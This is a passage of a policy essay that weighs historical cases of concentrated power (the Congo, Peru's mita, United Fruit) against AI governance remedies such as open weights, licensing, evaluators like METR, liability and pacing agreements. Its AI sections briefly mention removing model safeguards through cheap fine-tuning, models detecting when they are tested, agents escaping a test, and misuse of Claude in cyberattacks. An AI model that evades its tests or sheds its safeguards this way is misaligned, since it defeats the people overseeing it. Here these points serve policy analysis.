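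The companies stayed for only 14 years, but the damage lasted, which may be partly due to the kind of chiefs they left behind. Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the edge of one concession, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. People from those villages trusted one another more and were more willing to share money, perhaps because they had learned not to rely on their chiefs.

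### Forced miners and banana workers

Governments have done similar things without a company's help. From 1573 to 1812 the Spanish government in Peru and Bolivia ran a forced labour system, the *mita*, to supply workers to its silver and mercury mines. More than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their adult men at a time, some to mines 1,000 km away. A man who ran away lost his land and community, and then had to pay extra taxes as an outsider or attach himself to a large estate.

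Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, used the same kind of border comparison, limited to a stretch of southern Peru where elevation and ethnic make-up do not change at the boundary. In 2001, households in former mita districts consumed about 25% less than those just outside, and stunted growth among schoolchildren was about 6 percentage points more common. Some of this may come from later migration rather than directly from the mita. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found 47% fewer surnames in mita districts, which suggests that the system changed who settled where.

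Dell's explanation for the lasting poverty counts against the view that private power is always the greater threat. Spanish officials restricted large private estates inside the mita districts because they did not want landowners competing with the mines for scarce workers. Outside those districts the estates grew, and their owners had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built. These landowners did not set out to help ordinary people, and labourers were attached to their estates, but Dell concludes that they shielded people from a highly extractive state. A second power can therefore protect people from a dominant one even if its motives are selfish.

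From 1899 to 1984, the United Fruit Company, an American business, held almost 9% of Costa Rica's territory, where it was the only employer and required its workers to live on its plantations. Yet Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, found that the company raised living standards in the region for decades, because it had to attract and keep workers. It needed labour for its bananas all year, but many workers left during the coffee harvest, when they could earn good wages elsewhere. The company provided housing, schools and hospitals to persuade them to stay. In its 1925 annual report, it told managers to "take an interest in our people" if they hoped to keep them.

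The numbers come from *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, an earlier draft by the same two economists (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020). They studied part of the company's border that the government had redrawn in 1904 for reasons unrelated to the land's prospects. In 1973, households on the company's side were 29% less likely to be poor than those on the other side, and just over half of that gap closed over the next four decades. In the draft's model of the whole country, the company raised welfare by 2.9%, but it would have lowered welfare by 6% if workers had found it twice as hard to move. Assuming the effect changed at a steady rate, the benefit would have disappeared once workers were about 16% less mobile.

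That last figure is a rough calculation from a simulated result, but it suggests that the difference between a harsh employer and a tolerable one can be small. The company was less restrained elsewhere. In 1928 the Colombian army shot striking United Fruit workers, and in 1954 the CIA helped overthrow the elected president of Guatemala, whose land reform had taken some of the company's unused land. Governments carried out the violence in both cases, and historians disagree about how much the company's lobbying influenced the coup.

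### Why the strong coerce

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar explained slavery and serfdom by the scarcity of workers. Where land is plentiful, free workers can farm for themselves, so a landowner has to pay them nearly everything they produce. He can live off their work only by stopping them from leaving. Domar concluded that a society could have any two of free land, free peasants and a landowning class that does no work, but never all three. Russia fits his theory, because its nobles tied peasants to the land while the country was expanding. Western Europe fits less well, because serfdom declined there even though the Black Death had made workers scarce.

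*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model that can account for both outcomes. An employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", meaning anything that makes leaving more painful, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly judges. If a worker's best alternative is worth *u* and the guns reduce its value by *g*, the worker will accept any job worth at least *u* − *g*. For example, if life in a nearby town is worth 10 and the employer's threats reduce that value by 4, the worker will accept a job worth only 6.

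The employer pays a wage only if the work succeeds, and the chance of success, *a*, depends on how hard the worker tries. Each added unit of threat cuts the wage by one unit, which saves the employer *a* units on average, so the employer adds threats until the next unit costs *a*. For example, if the next unit costs *g*/10 when the employer already uses *g* units, a worker who succeeds half the time faces 5 units of threat, and one who succeeds 80% of the time faces 8.

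Poor alternatives therefore hurt workers in two ways. Workers will accept less, and because their effort costs less, the employer gets more of it and so gains more from threatening them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employers and workers, since the employer spends resources just to transfer money from workers to itself.

In this model, scarce labour has two opposite effects on coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercing them more profitable, as Domar thought. It also improves the offers they could get elsewhere, which makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. After the Black Death, serfs in western Europe could often get a better offer in a town. Serfdom spread in eastern Europe, where Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the fall in population probably raised the price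 of farm goods more than it improved the peasants' alternatives.

Employers can also use the law to worsen people's alternatives. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler studied 14 British sugar colonies in the Caribbean after slavery ended in 1838. Many people there could avoid plantation work by farming land they did not own. The economists argue that planters lobbied the colonial governments to evict and jail these farmers, which left more people with nothing but plantation wages. Spain's limits on private estates in the mita districts had much the same purpose.

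The difference in power between employers and workers was enormous in the Congo and still very large in Costa Rica. The theory explains the different results by what coercion cost the company and how easily workers could leave. Companies in the Congo had a king's permission to use force, whereas United Fruit's workers could leave to pick coffee. The theory is less useful for explaining why a powerful group might kill or neglect people whose work it doesn't need.

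### Wars and one-sided domination

Large differences in power do not seem to make wars between states more likely. The political scientist Stuart Bremer studied pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 in "Dangerous Dyads" (1992) and found that war was less likely to break out when one state was overwhelmingly stronger than the other. War may be more likely between near equals because each can expect to win. Relative strength mattered less than whether the two states shared a border.

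The political scientist James Fearon explained in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why a change in relative power can be dangerous in itself. War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement both prefer to fighting. But a state that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries dispute land worth 100 a year for two years. Country A would win a war today with 80% probability, at a cost of 10, so fighting now is worth 150 to it (80 a year for two years, minus 10). Next year its chance of winning will drop to 30%, and its rival could make it settle for 20. Even if the rival gives up all the land this year, peace is worth only 120 to A. The rival could promise A 60 for next year, which would leave both countries better off than war, but A has no reason to believe the promise,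 so it attacks now.

Bremer's result is weaker evidence against Howard than it looks. Peace between unequal states may only mean that the weaker one gives in without fighting. Bremer also counted only wars between recognised states, which excludes most colonial conquest. His data could not include the extreme violence that Congolese villagers suffered in 1902, for example. Howard was worried about domination, and a theory of when wars start does not explain how a winner treats people who have no means of fighting.

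Fearon's argument gives Howard more support, although it describes a different danger. If a company or country were gaining power quickly through AI, a rival that was falling behind might use force while the two were still fairly close, rather than wait for the gap to widen.

Howard's first claim is true if it means that large differences in power have often led to subjugation, as Bengal, the Congo and Peru show. But famous atrocities can't show that such differences usually lead to subjugation, because they leave out the cases where the strong didn't abuse the weak. The United States could easily have overpowered Canada at any time in the past century but hasn't tried. Citizens of a modern democracy would be helpless if their own army attacked them, yet most live their whole lives without that happening. A difference in power is one condition for subjugation, and the theory of coercion suggests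 at least two others, that the stronger side has something to gain and that the weaker side cannot get away.

### Whether only violence undoes it

The historian Walter Scheidel comes closest to supporting Howard's second claim. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), he surveys economic inequality from the Stone Age to the present and concludes that almost all large reductions were caused by four kinds of disaster: wars that mobilise whole societies, violent revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. In Japan, for instance, the share of income going to the richest 1% fell from about a fifth in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. Scheidel finds little evidence that peaceful reform has ever had a comparable effect, and notes that land reform mostly happened during or after violence, or under the threat of it.

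Scheidel's evidence covers income and wealth, but Howard's claim is about power. Wealth and power often go together, but poor people can gain the vote, the right to strike and protection from arbitrary arrest while the rich keep all their wealth. Plague also isn't violence in Howard's sense, because the Black Death raised wages in western Europe without anybody having to fight for them.

Political power has often spread without a revolution. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and the 1867 reform roughly doubled the number of voters. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that the wealthy men who controlled Parliament agreed to this because they feared revolution. A frightened elite can promise to tax itself and help the poor, but the poor expect it to break the promise once the danger has passed. The same problem causes the war in Fearon's theory. Giving poor people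 the vote solves it, because they can then enforce the promise themselves.

This explanation partly supports Howard, since it attributes reform to the threat of violence. But a threat that nobody carries out is very different from a civil war. The explanation also doesn't account for every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after years of petitions, and its male politicians can hardly have feared that women would overthrow them.

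Governments have also reduced the power of companies peacefully. Standard Oil once refined about 90% of America's oil. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies, and it complied. Its founder, John D. Rockefeller, kept his share of each new company and grew richer as their value rose. Scheidel would not count the break-up as levelling, because it ended the company's control of the market without reducing Rockefeller's fortune. The case is also weaker evidence than it seems about extreme differences in power, because Standard Oil was never stronger than the American government.

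The East India Company is a harder case because it did have an army. It ran short of money in 1772 and asked the British government for help. The next year, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law to begin supervising its rule in India. Further laws put its political decisions under government control in 1784 and ended its trading in 1833. Parliament did all this without attacking the company. But it took away the company's remaining power to rule only in 1858, after a huge and bloody rebellion in India. The British government then ruled India itself, so the transfer of power, though peaceful in London, did not make Indians free.

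Indians won independence in 1947 after decades of largely nonviolent protest, but even this case was only partly peaceful. The Second World War had exhausted Britain, and the partition of India killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about half the time, roughly twice as often as the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is because far more people will join a peaceful movement than an armed one. A large movement can halt work and commerce, and its members have relatives among the police and soldiers who would have to suppress it.

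People may prefer peaceful methods where the government is already weak, so the comparison doesn't prove that an armed group would double its chances by putting down its weapons. Peaceful campaigns have also done worse lately. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of them had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones. Howard was still wrong to say that violence was the only way, since some peaceful campaigns succeeded.

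Howard's essay contains several exceptions to this pattern. He admires the Enlightenment idea that everyone should have education and the vote, and many countries moved towards both by passing laws. He quotes the writer Rebecca Solnit on the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, which turned many people against Mexico's ruling party. That party lost the presidency in an ordinary election in 2000. He also cites the makers of leaded petrol, whose enormous profits did not stop legislators from eventually acting. Kennedy, too, implied that peaceful change is sometimes possible when he warned that violence becomes inevitable if leaders make such change impossible.

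Some systems of coercion ended mainly because they were no longer profitable. Spain abolished the mita in 1812, when the silver had run out. The companies Abir and Anversoise had contracts for 30 and 50 years, but they left the Congo after 14 years, when the rubber was nearly gone and their methods were causing outrage in Europe. That outrage helped persuade Belgium to take the colony from Leopold in 1908. The Belgian government still used forced labour there, so the people the companies had ruled remained subservient after the companies lost power.

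Howard's second claim is therefore false as he states it. A more careful version is that people with great power rarely give it up unless something makes keeping it worse for them. War and revolution have done that, but so have strikes, courts, unpaid debts and exhausted mines.

### What carries over to AI companies

The people who ruled Bengal, the Congo concessions and the mita districts had soldiers and territory, and most of their subjects could not easily leave. AI companies have no armies and govern no territory. Their employees can quit, and most of their customers can switch to a rival's model. These differences make the Congo an unreliable guide to what a company such as OpenAI or Google would do.

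However, the companies that ruled did not start with all these advantages. An emperor let the East India Company collect taxes, and a king let Abir and Anversoise run their own militias, with his army in reserve. The equivalent risk today is that a government hands some of its powers to a company, for example by letting the company's software decide whom the police should arrest. This is easier to watch for than a sudden corporate coup, because it usually requires the government to sign contracts or change laws.

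Weak governments were easier to push aside. Lowes and Montero note that in other parts of the Congo, peoples with more centralised governments seem to have resisted the companies better. The American and Chinese governments are much stronger than any precolonial kingdom, so the historical cases may be a better guide to what AI companies could do in small, poor countries that depend on foreign technology.

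United Fruit's history in Costa Rica suggests that competition protects people only while they can go elsewhere. AI customers may find that harder over time, as they store their records with one company and rebuild their work around its products. Companies can also lobby to remove the alternatives, as the Caribbean planters did. If AI companies persuaded governments to ban cheaper open models, customers would have fewer alternatives, even if a real danger justified the ban. This part of Howard's argument has the strongest historical support, and it doesn't depend on any company using violence.

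The theory of labour coercion fits AI less well in one respect. A company that could use AI instead of workers would have little reason to force anybody to work, or to build schools and hospitals as United Fruit did.

Peaceful ways of limiting power may also depend on conditions that AI could change. The campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied worked partly because soldiers refused to fire, and AI systems might not refuse. Howard suggests that AI surveillance could make even violent resistance useless, and the same surveillance could stop a peaceful movement before it grew. The past success of nonviolent campaigns would therefore be less reason for confidence after a government or company had automated its police than it is now.

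Parliament could set terms for the East India Company in 1773 because the company needed a loan. Governments lack this leverage over AI companies that can raise money from private investors.

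## What each remedy does to the other risk

Even before an AI company needs a loan, a government can license it, audit it, make it pay for damage or break it up. It can also encourage developers to give models away. Most of these remedies affect both the risk from corporate control and the risk from AI itself, and some reduce one by increasing the other.

### Publishing the weights

A company that sells access to a model can raise the price, ban a customer or change the model overnight, but it has no such control over someone who has downloaded the weights. Releasing the weights openly therefore reduces corporate control, and it also lets outside researchers look for faults the developer missed. But nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

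Removing a model's safeguards is cheap, because developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests only at the end of training, and a little more training can undo this. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues did so with the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start works better. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a small model's training data. The model resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material, but it could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because much of the knowledge a hacker needs is also needed to write good software.

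Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what other open models could do. A test like this is valuable before an irreversible decision. Its weakness is that it compares a new model with those already available, so it could miss a large increase in danger that builds up over many releases.

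Closed models don't prevent misuse either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work, and had got into a few of them. Anthropic noticed, banned the accounts and warned the victims, none of which the developer of a downloaded model could have done.

There is good evidence that AI helps defenders too. In August 2025, at the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, and the average task cost about $152. The teams agreed to publish their systems, but these relied heavily on closed commercial models, so the contest is only weak evidence that defenders need open weights.

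In 2026 Anthropic gave selected institutions its Mythos model before the public had anything similar, which suggests a compromise in which defenders get powerful models first. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, and by more in hacking, so defenders would have at least that long to repair their software. That is enough time for a company that can install a fix within three months, but not for a hospital that updates its machines once a year.

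In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. The timing of a discovery matters because whether it is such a recipe depends partly on what defences exist by then. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to an immune one. Nielsen also argues that the power a system confers matters more than whether it obeys, because an obedient superintelligence could do terrible harm for a doomsday cult. On that view, solving alignment would not make it safe to publish every model.

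Open release is therefore a good remedy for corporate control when the developer has measured the worst a model can do and defenders can cope with it, but a bad one when the model could help someone start a pandemic. Even at its best, open release does not change who controls computing power, and *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that open-source development may be only an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition.

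### Licences and compulsory tests

Licensing lowers the risk from AI systems only if the tests can find the danger, which is harder once models can detect testing. Licensing can also raise the risk of corporate control by keeping out new firms, and it gives officials a power they could abuse.

Someone will make these decisions with or without a law. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Fear of hackers was apparently only one reason. According to Transformer, officials also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to supply more customers as well as the government. The officials deciding who could have the model therefore also represented one of its customers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit its next model, and that informal negotiations ended both that restriction and the June order against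 Anthropic within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules.

The alternative is to let each company decide when its own model has become dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If Anthropic and METR can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, a less careful company could easily miss one or deliberately ignore it.

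Licensing doesn't have to cost small developers as much as large ones. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review an application for a new drug, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first one. A government can also test AI models at public expense, as AISI does in Britain. Neither arrangement would cover the security and record-keeping that a licence might require, so exempting companies far from the frontier would help them more than a discount.

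Delay is harder to fix. If a licence were granted automatically after, say, 60 days, a startup could plan around the date, but a dangerous model might reach the public because the agency was short of staff. It would be safer to fund enough testers and let companies challenge unreasonable delays in court.

### Outside evaluators

An evaluator embedded in an AI company can examine models that the public can't see and report findings that the company would rather keep private. This should lower both risks if the evaluator is independent, but critics say that METR, the first to get such access at Anthropic, is not.

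Townhall quotes Sacks calling METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The writer Kevin Bass claims that Anthropic shares belonging to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund the Good Ventures foundation and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth more than $7 billion in May. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving says the organization did not receive them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR received money from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, and that the grantmaker's co-founder Holden Karnofsky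 now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

METR says it is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them. It cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, once described a looser rule, under which most lab employees could give as long as their money stayed below half of the total. METR lists the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and AISI among its supporters, and also mentions grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Townhall, that fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor.

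METR's own list thus supports the charge of an indirect link to an Anthropic investor. It doesn't confirm the route Bass describes, because it includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though the list is incomplete. Some critics expect the link to bias METR toward going easy on Anthropic, while others expect it to make METR exaggerate dangers so that Congress passes rules Anthropic can afford.

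METR's published work is better evidence about its independence from Anthropic than its donors' investments are. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a small, badly framed survey of staff. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, which was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably have avoided both conclusions.

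In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) makes a better case against METR, one that doesn't depend on tracing money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last point would apply to any evaluator that a company lets in voluntarily, however independent its staff.

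Anthropic gives METR generous but limited access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

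METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but secrecy that slows a race also protects the leading company's advantage. A regulator could read the full evidence without passing it to Anthropic's competitors.

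Payment is another weakness. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those that hold equity in the company. Yet The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. If that is right, each year's payment is only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue, but it may matter a great deal to the managers responsible for the contract.

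The simplest answer is for a public body to choose the evaluators and pay them from a charge on all frontier companies, so that an evaluator can't lose a client by writing a harsh report. Two US states have moved partway toward this. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

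### Agreeing to slow down

Each AI company may believe it is more careful than its rivals and so conclude that it should keep going. Lawfare describes the result as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. An agreement to slow down could solve the problem if every leading company joined and outsiders could check that they kept to it.

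An agreement between AI companies on the pace of development could also be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, whatever the reason for them, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could describe a deal on pace as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protection for joint research would only partly cover such a deal.

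Older cases suggest why judges might be unsympathetic. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 1978 a professional association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because the law assumes that competition is good and only Congress can make an exception.

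In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. His concern makes economic sense. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would normally help everyone outside it, but if regulation also kept newcomers out, the leaders could slow down without losing customers. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver, since his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

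Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They propose a way to structure safety talks without one until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Current law leaves room for such talks. In 2014 the antitrust authorities said that companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. The article advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, keep sensitive business information out of it and go on making their own decisions.

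Under those conditions, OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents had escaped from a test, and each company could then decide alone whether to postpone a model. But they could not promise each other that they would wait. The 2014 declaration doesn't necessarily cover agreements about pace or release dates, and legal experts were still debating the question in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors about it.

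Supporters of clearer protection reply that uncertainty does harm even if the talks are legal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may discourage labs from testing jointly and sharing safety information, even when this would clearly benefit the public. A second Lawfare article suggests that Congress could protect safety cooperation as it already protects the sharing of cybersecurity information. Written advice from the Justice Department on a specific plan would remove much of the uncertainty without exempting anyone from the law.

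A law is a better way to control the pace of development than a private agreement. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait before using a new model to build the next one, the companies would be obeying a statute rather than making a deal. Amodei also prefers regulation because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate, but it would not bind foreign ones. If foreign rivals kept going, a 60- to 90-day wait would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead. That would weaken the American companies' hold on the market, but it might also put a less careful developer in the lead.

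### Making companies pay for harm

Unlike the cost of an audit, the cost of liability depends on the damage a company causes. If a startup's product caused $10,000 of damage a year and a large company's caused $100 million, each would pay for its own damage, and a startup that harmed nobody would pay nothing. This makes liability attractive to people who worry about barriers to entry.

But a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could remove the risk by spending $2 billion. The precaution would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion), so it is well worth its cost to society. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million, and it saves money by taking the risk. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worse for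 smaller companies, which have less to lose, and liability provides no deterrent at all against a disaster that would leave no courts to enforce it.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if any plant has a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. Each operator would have to pay for another's mistake, so they all have a reason to watch one another. Frontier AI companies could set up a similar fund, although $16 billion would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion disaster. Insurance also brings back part of the barrier to entry, because insurers with little experience of AI accidents may charge new companies a lot.

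The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could instead award punitive damages after smaller accidents that might easily have been catastrophes. The Hugging Face break-in would be a natural candidate. A company would then pay for the risks it took while it could still afford to. Estimating what might have happened would be difficult, and the plan would probably need new legislation, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm.

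Strict liability for anything done with a model would discourage open release, because a developer can't supervise people who have downloaded it. Howard wanted to avoid this by making the user responsible. A compromise would hold developers liable only if they skipped reasonable tests before release.

Liability does little to limit concentrated power. If an obedient AI system helps its owner gain influence over a government, it may not have caused any injury a court would recognise, so there may be nobody who can sue.

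### More competition, or a stronger agency

Competition policy targets corporate control directly. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* recommends stricter scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, and clear rules that apply before harm occurs. It would also keep companies out of neighbouring markets, for example by preventing chip designers from investing in AI developers. *An Antimonopoly Approach* likewise favours rules set in advance, which it expects to work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards.

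The main objection is that more competitors could speed up the race. In "Racing to the Precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could win a race by neglecting safety. They found that adding teams could make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks mattered more than skill. Having more developers also creates more chances for an accident, even if nobody hurries. If each has an independent 2% chance of a serious accident over five years, the chance of at least one is about 6% with three developers and 18% with ten.

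This is a good reason to be wary of subsidising new frontier laboratories, but it doesn't apply to most of what AI Now proposes. Stopping Google from owning part of Anthropic, or Nvidia from buying Hugging Face, would spread power among more companies without adding a team to the race. Helping customers switch between existing models would do the same, but it would also increase competition between their developers. Safety rules that applied to every frontier developer would reduce what any of them could gain by cutting corners.

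Ramzanali and Lenhart want a single new expert agency to require AI safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. They compare American technology law to software that programmers have patched too often. In 1973, for example, a committee proposed principles for handling personal data, which Congress applied to federal agencies but not to companies. Congress later protected video rental records because a reporter had obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. They think a law for frontier models alone would be another patch, because Congress never properly regulated the data, cloud and search businesses behind AI.

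They also doubt that the industry can supervise itself through a body like FINRA. FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and has a government agency behind it. An AI version without these would have much less authority over its members.

The proposal has critics who share its aims. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), lists an AI-only regulator among the demands that would free the industry from ordinary law, along with immunity for collusion and the removal of state laws. An agency that also covered the cloud and data businesses would partly address her objection, particularly if people could still sue the companies and states could still pass their own laws.

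An agency with two goals may neglect one of them. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first. Competition and safety would conflict less often than promotion and safety did, and it helps if the officials who write a safety rule also have to consider its effect on small firms. The greater danger is that a president who controlled the agency could use all its powers against a company that displeased him. Judicial review and fixed criteria would limit that danger but would also slow the agency's response in an emergency.

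### Measures that lower both risks

A regulator could require companies to disclose which models they use internally and what for. The public now sees only the models they release. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such estimates are unreliable, but a regulator who knew nothing about these models could not judge how close they were to escaping control or how far ahead Anthropic was.

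The information should go to the regulator in confidence. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the danger also grew when teams knew more about each other's progress, because a team that knew it was slightly behind had more reason to take risks.

Whistleblower protection also works against both dangers, and employees of AI companies have had reason to want it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, the Townhall column responded by listing the funders of people who had shared his post. If employees could take documents to a regulator, officials could check a warning without guessing at the motives behind it.

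Thresholds that rise with the frontier mainly prevent a side effect of fixed ones, which cover more companies as training runs grow. A law could, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest known run, and officials could update the figure each year. This would settle most of the dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP, because companies far from the frontier would stay exempt. On its own, though, a rising threshold would eventually stop covering models that were still dangerous. It lowers both risks only if the law also covers any model, whatever its size, that shows a specified ability such as helping to design a biological weapon.

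| Remedy | Effect on the risk from AI systems, including misuse | Effect on the risk from corporate control |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | raises it if the model has dangerous abilities | lowers it, but computing power stays concentrated |
| Licences and compulsory tests | lower it if the tests find the danger | raise it if small firms must comply or officials can refuse freely |
| Embedded evaluators | lower it | lower it if a public body chooses and pays them |
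| Private agreement to slow down | lowers it if all the leaders join | raises it |
| Waiting period set by law | lowers it unless foreign rivals take the lead | little effect if it covers only the frontier |
| Liability | lowers it for harms a company can pay for | little effect |
| Limits on mergers and on owning neighbouring businesses | little effect | lower it |
| More frontier developers | raise it | lower it |
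| Agency for safety and competition | lowers it if the agency is competent | lowers it, but adds to the power of officials |
| Confidential disclosure of internal use | lowers it | lowers it |
| Whistleblower protection | lowers it | lowers it |
| Rising compute threshold with a test for dangerous abilities | lowers it | lowers it compared with a fixed threshold |

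## How the two risks compare in likelihood, timing and reversibility

A government that encourages open weights, or licenses only a few developers, accepts more of one risk to reduce the other. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which risk is greater.

### How the measure changes the ranking

In an invented example, there is a 30% chance over the next 20 years that a few companies entrench their control over society, and a 2% chance that people lose control of AI. Since the first outcome is 15 times as likely, loss of control is the greater risk in expected harm only if it would do more than 15 times as much harm as corporate control.

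Someone who expects a few years of chaos might choose a value below 15, while someone who expects extinction and counts everyone who would never be born might choose a value in the millions. With a value that high, loss of control would rank first even if its probability were one in a million.

| What counts | Chance of corporate control | Chance of loss of control | Loss of control is greater if *H* exceeds |
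|---|---|---|---|
| All harm over 20 years | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| First five years, if companies entrench themselves quickly | 10% | 0.2% | 50 |
| First five years, if companies entrench themselves slowly | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| Only permanent harm over 20 years | 3% | 2% | 1.5 |

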